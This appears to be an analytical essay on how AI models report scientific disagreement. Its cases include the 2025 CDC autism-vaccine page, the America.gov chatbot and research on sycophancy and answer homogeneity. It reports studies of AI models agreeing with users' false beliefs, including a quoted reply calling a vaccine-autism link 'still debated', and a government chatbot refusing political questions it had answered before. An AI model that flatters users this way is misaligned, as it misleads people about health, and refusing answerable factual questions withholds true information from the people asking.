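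A test of how an assistant reports scientific disagreement would be fairer if it included both questions on which experts mostly agree and questions on which they are divided. Researchers could choose questions on which surveys have already measured expert opinion, ask an assistant what share of experts hold each view, and calculate the average gap between its figures and the surveys'. Suppose three surveys find that 97%, 75% and 50% of experts accept a claim. An assistant that always reports 97% will be off by an average of 23 points, and one that always reports 50% will be off by an average of 24. If the test used only the first question, the assistant that always reports 97% would show no error.

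Suitable surveys exist for climate science, and the University of Chicago regularly polls leading economists, but most fields have nothing similar. The score also wouldn't work for vitamin D screening or the daily glass of wine. People would have to read the answers and judge whether the one on vitamin D admitted that the evidence was missing, and whether the one on wine separated the risk from the question of whether it is worth taking.

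## When government agencies and scientific bodies contradict each other

An assistant that searches the web has to choose between pages, and preferring official ones is usually sensible. A health agency employs specialists, reviews the evidence and doesn't sell supplements. But this preference helps users only while the agency reports what the evidence shows. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped reporting what the evidence shows on its page about autism and vaccines.

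### How the CDC's page changed

The CDC's web page used to say that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. According to AP's *CDC website changed to contradict scientific conclusion that vaccines don't cause autism*, the new version appeared on 19 November. It says that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence, because studies "have not ruled out" a link with the vaccines given to infants.

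Changes to such pages normally went through the agency's own specialists. CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* reports that political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC, devised this one without them. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, later told *The New York Times* that he had personally ordered it.

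The CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* page still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism*". Bill Cassidy, a senator and physician whose vote was critical to Kennedy's confirmation, had said that Kennedy's side promised to keep such statements on the website. In November 2025, the CDC explained in a note at the bottom of the page that the heading remained because of an agreement with Cassidy. In the current note, the CDC says only that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. An assistant that retrieved only the heading would quote the page correctly but convey the opposite of its argument.

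### What the research shows

Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, counted more than 40 high-quality studies of vaccines and autism since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries. KEYT's *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (2025) describes one such study, which followed more than 650,000 Danish children, about 6,500 of whom were diagnosed with autism. Children who received the MMR vaccine were no more likely to develop autism than those who did not, even if they had an autistic sibling.

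A large study can show that any increase in risk must be small, but no study can show that the increase is exactly zero. The Danish researchers estimated that vaccinated children developed autism at 0.93 times the rate of unvaccinated children, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. The top of that range is a 2% increase, or about two extra cases per 10,000 children. If a conclusion were unscientific whenever studies had "not ruled out" a risk, hardly any statement about safety would count as scientific.

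The CDC acknowledges on its page that official reviews found no association between MMR and autism, with a "high strength of evidence". It objects that the studies were observational and might have missed a vulnerable group of children. Observational studies have such limits, but the CDC also relies on much weaker observational evidence, namely that autism diagnoses and the number of infant vaccines have both risen since the 1980s. Wider awareness and changes in diagnosis appear to explain much of the rise in autism.

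The page's argument is stronger for some of the other vaccines. It quotes reviews from 2012, 2014 and 2021 that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The CDC's old wording covered all vaccines and didn't convey that the direct evidence was much stronger for MMR.

But the new page goes further, claiming that for each of the infant vaccines, no study supports the view that it doesn't cause autism. Several infant vaccines contain aluminium, and the page cites a large Danish study that found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders from such vaccines. The page picks out one result from the study's supplementary tables, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. A single result like this is weak evidence if it is one of many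 comparisons. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effect, the chance that at least one will look statistically significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

A careful answer to a parent would therefore say that large studies have found no link between MMR and autism, and that there is no good evidence that any other vaccine causes it, though researchers have studied some of the others less directly.

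### How doctors and scientists replied

After the CDC changed its messaging on autism and vaccines, the American Academy of Pediatrics called on the agency to stop amplifying false claims, and the Autism Science Foundation said it was "appalled". Debra Houry, the CDC's former chief medical officer, said she would not trust the agency's information on autism (CIDRAP News, *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*). Black Enterprise's *Health Leaders Criticize CDC Website Change With False Information* (2025) reports that officials in Illinois, New York and Hawaii also rejected the CDC's claim. Official sources now contradicted one another.

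The health department defended the new wording as "gold standard science" and said that public health agencies had ignored or dismissed research suggesting how vaccines might cause autism. One researcher who criticized the wording told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that most of the CDC's other information on autism was accurate and helpful.

An official statement is evidence for a claim only if the agency would have been less likely to make the statement if the claim were false. This is usually true when staff scientists review the studies before a page changes. Kennedy had promoted the idea of a link long before he ordered this change, so the page would probably say much the same whatever the studies had found. Someone who knows this should give the new wording very little weight. Software that ranks a page highly because its address ends in ".gov" would not take this into account.

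### A chatbot limited to official sources

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, CBS's medical correspondent Gounder (2026) describes asking it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. Gounder reports that the chatbot got some things right and others wrong, and that its health answers cite agencies Kennedy runs.

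If the chatbot used only government pages, as promised, it couldn't cite the pediatricians' statement or the Danish research to correct the CDC's page. It could at most cite another government page that contradicted it. On climate change, the same restriction did no harm because the federal pages the chatbot cited were still accurate. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) describes an answer that drew on those pages and attributed recent warming largely to human emissions, although President Trump has called climate change a hoax.

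The chatbot also contradicted Trump about the 2020 election at first, but while he was still speaking at the launch, it began replying that it couldn't answer "political questions", such as whether he had been impeached. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on 30 September the chatbot declined an election question it had answered the day before, but still rejected Trump's claim about record inflation under President Biden.

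The cause of this is uncertain, although Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, called it censorship and *Fortune*'s headline blamed the White House. Lotz (2026) reports in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that she got a refusal on the morning of 30 September while a colleague in Arkansas got an answer, and that she was getting answers again later that day. The site runs on both Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, which may treat the same question differently, and it can reuse stored answers for up to two hours. Someone may also have changed the site's instructions, which the public can't see. The agency that Lotz asked about them did not immediately respond.

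These refusals concerned politics more than science, but vaccines and climate change are political subjects too. A filter that blocked them would prevent false answers, but it would also withhold true ones, and a parent who got no answer might turn to a worse source.

### The 2025 order on "unbiased" AI

In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers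 unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

The order works through federal contracts. A company that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the system. The rules would cover models that an agency buys for a site such as America.gov, but not what ChatGPT tells a parent at home. They could still affect the parent indirectly, since a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may not want to maintain two versions.

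The two principles don't rank federal agencies above medical academies, or the reverse. The order's wording leaves room for a federal official to argue that the information on autism is now "contradictory", because the CDC and the pediatricians disagree, and that a model should therefore call the question uncertain. It also leaves room for the company to answer that only *reliable* information counts, and that a page written without the agency's scientists isn't reliable on this point.

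### Kennedy's "second opinion"

On the day America.gov launched, Kennedy told the Make America Healthy Again summit that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". His example, quoted in Defend Public Health's *Whopper of the Week* (2026), was a patient with a thousand-page medical record and a six-minute appointment, too short for the doctor to read it all. He also said that AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" and that officials would never again be able to dominate them by telling them to trust the experts.

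Kennedy makes a good point about the long record, but reading more of it doesn't make a system better informed than every doctor. Perrone (2026) notes in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* that studies in which AI outperformed doctors generally gave it detailed written cases. Patients often leave out facts the AI needs, as many participants did in Bean and colleagues' experiment.

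Zeke Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, replied that Kennedy had misunderstood how AI works. AI draws together the medical literature, he said, so people who consult it get medical expertise. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, agreed that AI would give patients more insight into their health, but expected it to support mainstream medical advice more than Kennedy's contrarian views. A spokesperson for the health department said that Emanuel was describing "one narrow use" of the technology, and that Kennedy wanted people to compare their own health data with the evidence and make better decisions with their doctors.

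Emanuel's reply assumes that the people who configure an assistant let it follow the medical literature. Collins and colleagues' customised ChatGPT followed fringe physics papers because it was instructed to, and a chatbot confined to government pages has a similar weakness. When an assistant is free to use the wider literature, Kennedy is right that people can check what officials tell them, and they can also use it to check his own department's website.

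### What commercial assistants said after the change

The most direct evidence is an informal test from October 2026, nearly a year after the change. Ross (2026), in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, reports that staff at a University of Pennsylvania research centre asked ChatGPT several questions, including whether the measles vaccine can cause autism. ChatGPT answered that the best available evidence shows it does not. It also gave the CDC's recommendation of two doses, but did not adopt the agency's new position on autism.

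The staff then asked ChatGPT for help refusing the vaccine. When they requested key papers on the health risks of MMR, it said it would separate papers on real side effects from those that later research had contradicted or journals had retracted, but it didn't list any. When they asked what to tell a doctor to support a decision not to vaccinate, it suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to help with questions for the pediatrician. The test covered one assistant and a few questions, and Ross doesn't give the model version.

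*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) collected 5,400 answers about vaccine safety from six systems and scored them from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (the consensus position). When users gave no information about their views, GPT averaged 9.80, Claude 8.44 and Grok 6.98. Some simulated users expressed views ranging from strong scepticism about vaccine safety to strong acceptance of the evidence. Grok's answers moved markedly towards those views, while GPT's barely moved and Claude's didn't move.

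One popular assistant might therefore repeat a sceptical parent's doubts while another challenges them. GPT-5.5 alone scored all the answers, which may have favoured GPT. The questions also weren't about the CDC's page. Researchers could measure that page's influence by asking an assistant about vaccines and autism while supplying the old page, the new page or neither.

### Three rules for an assistant

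Developers could have an assistant follow the official source, follow the scientific consensus, or report the conflict and its history. The CDC's page is a hard case for following the official source. Following the consensus should also be tested on an equally hard case, in which an agency was right before most experts were.

In the early twentieth century, pellagra was common in the American South. It causes rashes, diarrhoea and dementia, and it killed thousands. A privately funded commission concluded that it was probably an infection, and many doctors agreed. Joseph Goldberger of the US Public Health Service noticed that staff in asylums and orphanages didn't catch it from the people they looked after. When he improved the food at two Mississippi orphanages, the disease almost disappeared. In 1915 he fed 11 healthy prisoners mostly corn and other starches, and six developed signs of pellagra.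 The Public Health Service recommended a better diet while prominent specialists still defended the infection theory. By the late 1930s researchers had shown that the diet lacked niacin, a B vitamin.

| Rule | Autism and vaccines, 2025 | Pellagra, 1916 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the official source | Wrong: treats a link as an open question | Right: blames diet |
| Follow the consensus | Right: no link | Wrong: suspects an infection |
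| Report the conflict and its history | Right, if it says which side has the evidence | Right, if it describes the experiments |

Although there is one case of each kind, the first two rules aren't equally good. Agencies usually take their conclusions from the experts, so an agency is rarely ahead of them. The expert consensus is also harder to tamper with, because a health secretary can have a web page rewritten in a day but can't change 40 studies from seven countries.

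In both cases, reporting the conflict works only if the assistant words it well. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives an example of a sycophantic reply to a user who asks how vaccines cause autism. The reply mentions "various theories" and calls the picture "complex and still debated" without stating the consensus. An assistant that said only that the CDC and the pediatricians disagree would create the same false balance.

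A better answer would begin with the finding that large studies show no link between MMR and autism. It would add that a CDC page has called the question open since November 2025, that the health secretary ordered this wording without involving the agency's scientists, and that the page cites no study showing that vaccines cause autism. If the answer left the page out, a parent who later came across it might think the assistant had hidden something. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) reports that when official guidance changes, people online often present the change as proof that earlier statements were "lies".

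The reason for the disagreement can also help the assistant decide which side to put first. Goldberger had new experiments that other researchers could repeat, whereas the CDC's page announced research that the department had yet to do. When an agency departs from the consensus because of new evidence, an assistant should describe that evidence prominently and say that specialists haven't yet accepted it. When the agency offers no new evidence, the assistant should put the consensus first.

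Software could help find these cases by comparing an official page with its archived versions and with advice from other countries' health agencies and professional bodies. If the page suddenly differed from all of them, that would prompt a closer look at it without lowering the agency's rank on every subject. The CDC's advice on measles doses, for example, could stay near the top of the results.

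## What happens when many people rely on a few systems

Comparing a CDC page with the advice of other countries' health agencies is useful only because those agencies could have reached a different conclusion. If they all copied the CDC, their agreement would not be further evidence that the CDC is right. People who check one AI answer against another face the same problem, because sources that seem separate may depend on the same model.

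### When agreement is evidence

Two sources are independent on a question if a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by the other more likely. Independent sources can still agree most of the time because both are usually right.

Goldman's example of the opposite is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose a novice knows that the guru accepts a claim, and then hears that a follower accepts it too. By Bayes' rule, the follower's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

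P(follower agrees | claim true, guru accepts it) / P(follower agrees | claim false, guru accepts it).

A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the novice learns nothing from the agreement. Goldman adds that this is true even if the follower isn't completely loyal. Someone who repeats the guru only 40% of the time still adds nothing if he is as likely to repeat a false claim as a true one. A second opinion counts if the person giving it might have caught the guru's mistake, either by running a separate experiment or by looking for objections to the guru's reasons.

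Coady denies that this principle holds in general, and a copied opinion may indeed carry some information if the copier chose carefully whom to copy. But Coady thinks that research on information cascades captures part of what Goldman meant. In a cascade, people follow others' earlier decisions and disregard their own evidence, so nobody else learns of that evidence. For example, a pharmacist who has seen two customers fall ill after using a salt substitute might say nothing because every AI assistant she asks calls it safe.

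Suppose a woman consults three sources about the substitute, each wrong 10% of the time, and goes with the majority. If the sources are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

If all three repeat the same model, the chance stays at 10%, because she has read one source three times. If they repeat it on half the questions and work independently on the rest, the chance is 6.4%.

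Independent sources also help her notice errors. If the first one misleads her, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the other two will contradict it. If all three repeat one model, they will never disagree.

Sharing a model concentrates mistakes on the same questions without increasing the total number of mistakes. Suppose a million people ask the same ten questions and 10% of the answers are wrong, which makes a million wrong answers. If their sources are independent, about 100,000 people get a wrong answer to each question, and most of them know somebody who heard the right one. If they all use a single model that always gives the same reply, everyone gets a wrong answer to the same question and right answers to the other nine. Real assistants are less uniform, since their answers can vary from day to day.

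### How alike AI answers are

Similar answers are a problem only when they are wrong. If every assistant reports that MMR vaccines don't cause autism, that may be because the evidence is overwhelming. But in Thelwall's test of retracted papers, three models from different developers all missed the same 125 of 161 retractions. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have had only about 98 in common. The models had probably learned from much of the same text, in which some retractions hardly appear.

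A search engine may not be an independent check either. Google's top results were rarely right on the health questions that every model tested by Fernández-Pichel and colleagues got wrong.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared the variety of AI answers with that of search results. They had 27 models write about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall, using 200 differently worded prompts for each. Software then split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. The researchers measured variety as

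D = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. If a model makes four claims equally often, D is 4. If it makes one of them 85% of the time and the other three 5% each, D is only 1.8.

The claims in Google's top 40 results had an average variety score of 3,110, which was 18.7% higher than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the highest-scoring model. Newer models generally produced more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. Giving models search results raised their scores by about 70% on average. Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more.

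Variety also depended on whose knowledge the models had learned. For topics from five of eight countries, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language one. The local-language Wikipedia was not a significantly better match for any of the eight.

These scores describe what the public as a whole might come across, since hardly anyone reads 40 pages or asks a question 200 ways. They also count false claims the same as true ones. A set of pages about potassium would score higher if a few supplement sellers contradicted the medical guideline, so an assistant's lower score is not necessarily a fault.

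A better-known claim about sameness has weaker support. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors involving time, and reported that the answers formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. They called this an "Artificial Hivemind". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, along with many rarer images.

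Jiang and colleagues counted two answers as alike if their similarity score exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of pairs expressing different ideas passed that threshold merely because they answered the same prompt. The pairs in the original study passed two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. But neither team collected metaphors from people, who may use river metaphors just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt made the answers more varied.

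When assistants give similar answers, they can affect which questions people think of, as well as what they believe. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) warns that a few models could take on the mass media's agenda-setting role, making some subjects prominent and leaving others out. For example, if every assistant discusses salt substitutes only in terms of blood pressure, few people will think to ask about their kidneys.

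### The argument for knowledge collapse

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) argues that cheap AI answers could progressively narrow the information available to people and their sense of what is worth looking for. Peterson represents the truth about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, 25 people each choose to learn the traditional way, learn from AI, or not learn. The traditional way draws a point from anywhere on the curve, while AI is cheaper but draws only from the middle. The 100 most recent draws make up public knowledge. People earn more when their draw brings public knowledge closer to the truth, which gives them a reason to seek out what is missing.

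Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0.09 when AI is no cheaper than the traditional route, 0.22 when it is 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when it is half the price. Peterson reports that public knowledge is 2.3 times further from the truth with the 20% discount than with none.

These figures depend heavily on the model's settings. By default, AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which is over a third of the distribution. Leaving out only what lies beyond two standard deviations does little harm. The loss keeps growing only if each new generation mistakes what it inherits for everything there is to know, though the tails shrink even without that assumption. The damage is also smaller when people quickly notice that rare knowledge is valuable.

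Wright and colleagues' results suggest that real assistants now leave out less than they used to. Peterson's model also treats everything in the tails as true. On real scientific questions, the tails contain neglected findings but also fringe physics papers and miracle cures, so the public can be better informed when assistants leave some of that material out.

AI answers can spread even through articles that people write themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films and then writes an article based on its list. Software that detects AI text wouldn't flag the article, and another assistant's search might return it as though it were a separate source. Writers who relied on Google's top results spread them in a similar way, but AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce.

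In a second model of knowledge collapse, good AI advice causes the harm. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that a good decision requires both shared general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. Working something out yourself adds to both. For instance, a doctor who investigates why her patient's potassium rose learns how to treat him, and may publish a case report that helps other doctors. If AI tells her what to do, the patient may do just as well, but nobody writes the report. In the model, general knowledge can eventually vanish if AI advice is accurate enough and people readily reduce their own effort.

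*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the paper never measures how much people cut back, although its main result depends on that amount. The model also assumes that AI can't create general knowledge, an assumption that is increasingly hard to defend. The critique accepts that people may do too little of the work that benefits everyone else. Researchers could look for this in medicine by checking whether doctors publish fewer case reports once they start using AI.

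In a third model, AI learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, found that systems trained on local or topic-specific data improved learning in every environment they modelled. Replacing those systems with a single global one made learning worse in at least one respect. This is some reason to keep specialised services, such as a kidney charity's own assistant, though a general system could do better on other subjects.

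### When the answer follows the user

An assistant can also copy the view of the person asking, in which case its agreement gives her no new reason to believe it. If assistants do this with millions of people, those who doubt a finding and those who accept it will both be told they are right.

Researchers measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several, including agreement with false claims, support for users' political views and failure to question how they framed a problem. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares how many considerations a chatbot raises for and against what the user is inclined to do, so an answer can count as sycophantic even if it contains no false statements.

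*From Preference Data to Personalization*, which Meta researchers published in October 2026, counts only inappropriate agreement, since agreeing with a true claim is correct. The reply quoted earlier, which called a link between vaccines and autism "still debated", counts because it treated a settled question as open after the user presupposed an answer. The reply comes from a hand-picked set of examples, so it does not show how often assistants do this.

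The researchers also sent 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase.

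The models gave the least correction to users who seemed least open to it. Without a profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who sounded defensive or wanted support, but with only 14% from users who invited criticism. Suppose a model also agrees with 95% of true claims. If a user is 50% confident in a claim, the model's agreement should raise her confidence to about 87% if she invited criticism, but only to about 74% if she sounded defensive.

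These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the users were invented and many messages concerned moral or personal matters.

### One-sided questions in search and chat

Users can also get one-sided answers from an assistant that isn't sycophantic by asking one-sided questions. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real health conversations, contrasts asking whether a particular drug will work for a condition with asking which drug would be best. The first question can be harmless if the drug is suitable, but it doesn't prompt the assistant to mention a better one.

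An early experiment found that chatbots encourage people to ask questions that favour their own side. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 Americans research universal health care, sanctuary cities or student debt, using either a conventional search engine or a chatbot. Both drew on the same balanced collection of documents. On a measure of how far people's queries favoured their own side, search engine users scored 1.5% and chatbot users 15–16%, whether or not the chatbot linked to its sources.

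However, the chatbot users' attitudes and essays ended up no more one-sided. They did agree with a new article that supported their side about 1.8 points more than with an opposing one on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 points for search engine users. In a second experiment, with 213 people, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made queries even more one-sided.

The balanced documents may have kept people's own questions from skewing what they read, which an ordinary web search might not do. But a newer experiment, *Search or Chat?* (2026), also found little difference between a search engine and a chatbot. People who read about long-debated topics expanded their arguments and reflected on them about equally with either tool. Exploratory results suggested that the strength of their attitudes and their intellectual humility mattered more than the tool.

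Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that people choose search terms that reflect what they already believe, and that both search engines and AI tools return results that fit those terms closely. For example, people who look up salt substitutes will read about dangers or benefits depending on which they asked about. The research covered 21 studies with 9,906 participants (Price, 2025, *Journal Article*).

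Prompting people to correct for their narrow searches helped only a little. People were more willing to change their beliefs when a search engine and a chatbot built by the researchers gave them broader results. Developers may therefore achieve more by broadening answers than by advising users to ask better questions. On a settled question, a broader answer should include more of the evidence rather than an opposing side, which would create false balance.

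### Whether this is new

Assistants can tailor their answers to each user and still all leave out the same information. Suppose every assistant has learned a version of the salt trial that omits the kidney warning. An assistant tells a user who likes the idea of a salt substitute that it is a sensible choice, and tells a nervous user that she is right to be careful. Neither answer includes the warning, so if the two users compare answers, they will find a disagreement that reflects their own starting views but won't learn about the warning.

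Older media also gave large audiences the same message and sorted people by outlook. Peterson notes that people once feared a handful of television channels would make everyone alike, while newspapers adapted their message to particular communities. Newspapers were often poor checks on one another because many of them repeated the same exaggerated press releases. Search engines sent most readers to the same few pages. Fears about sorting may have been overstated, since some research that Sharma and colleagues review found that people avoid opposing views less than the theory of online "filter bubbles" predicts.

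Assistants should therefore be compared with these media rather than with a public that reads widely and independently. Even so, a newspaper's rivals and critics could see its slant, whereas usually only one person sees a tailored answer.

### What would show a change in public belief

Average belief can hide the effect of tailoring. Suppose researchers follow equal numbers of people who doubt and people who accept a true claim, and measure their belief on a 100-point scale. The figures below are hypothetical.

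| | Doubters | Accepters | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before using assistants | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| After tailored answers | 20 | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| After the same correct answer | 55 | 85 | 70 | 30 |
| After the same wrong answer | 20 | 50 | 35 | 30 |

Tailored answers widen the gap in people's beliefs without changing the average belief. When everyone gets the same answer, the gap narrows, and the average belief shows whether the answer brought people closer to the truth.

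The experiments so far don't provide this evidence. Some show that one conversation can change a person's mind, and others compare tools over a single session. KFF's polls cover a longer period but can't isolate the effect of AI. In the experiment proposed earlier, researchers encourage a random half of participants to ask an assistant about vaccines. This could test for tailoring if researchers also measured the gap between doubters and accepters, in addition to the average.

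Researchers would also need to know whether those participants had received different answers. They could adapt the method of *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), which pairs positively and negatively worded questions about the same treatment and gives the model the same evidence for both.

Researchers could test whether a widely used model makes its users' beliefs more alike by tracking those beliefs when the model's answers change. If an assistant stops making a particular mistake in May, its regular users should start to abandon the false belief soon afterwards, while non-users' beliefs should change less. Users' beliefs should not shift in the same way on questions where the assistant's answers stayed the same. Developers rarely announce when a particular answer changes, but researchers could find the date by asking the assistant the same questions every day, as Full Fact did.
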